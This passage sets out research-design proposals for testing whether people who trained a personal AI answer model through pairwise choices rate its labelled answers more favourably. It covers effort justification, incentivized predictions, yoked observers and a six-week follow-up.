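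Effort justification predicts that the labels will matter more to people who made 400 choices. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that feelings of ownership depend on whether people recognize themselves in a thing rather than on how much work they put in. If they are right, the labels should matter about equally to both groups, because both copies learned from the same number of choices. The researchers should therefore vary the work and also ask people how strongly they feel that the copy is theirs. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as the bias would take about four times as many people as detecting the bias.

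After each comparison, participants would predict which answer most held-out raters would prefer, and earn a bonus for being right. If the labels changed participants' own choices but not these predictions, participants would be fond of their copy without overestimating its general appeal. If the labels changed both, politeness would be a less likely explanation, because polite but wrong predictions would cost participants money.

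To measure the effect of the training work itself, a study needs yoked observers, who would read the same pairs of answers as the trainers but sort them by topic instead of choosing between them. Both groups would then rate unlabeled answers from a copy that neither had helped to train, on a scale from 1 to 7. Comparing their average ratings would show whether the work makes people harsher or more generous in general. Repeating all the ratings six weeks later would show whether any of these effects last.
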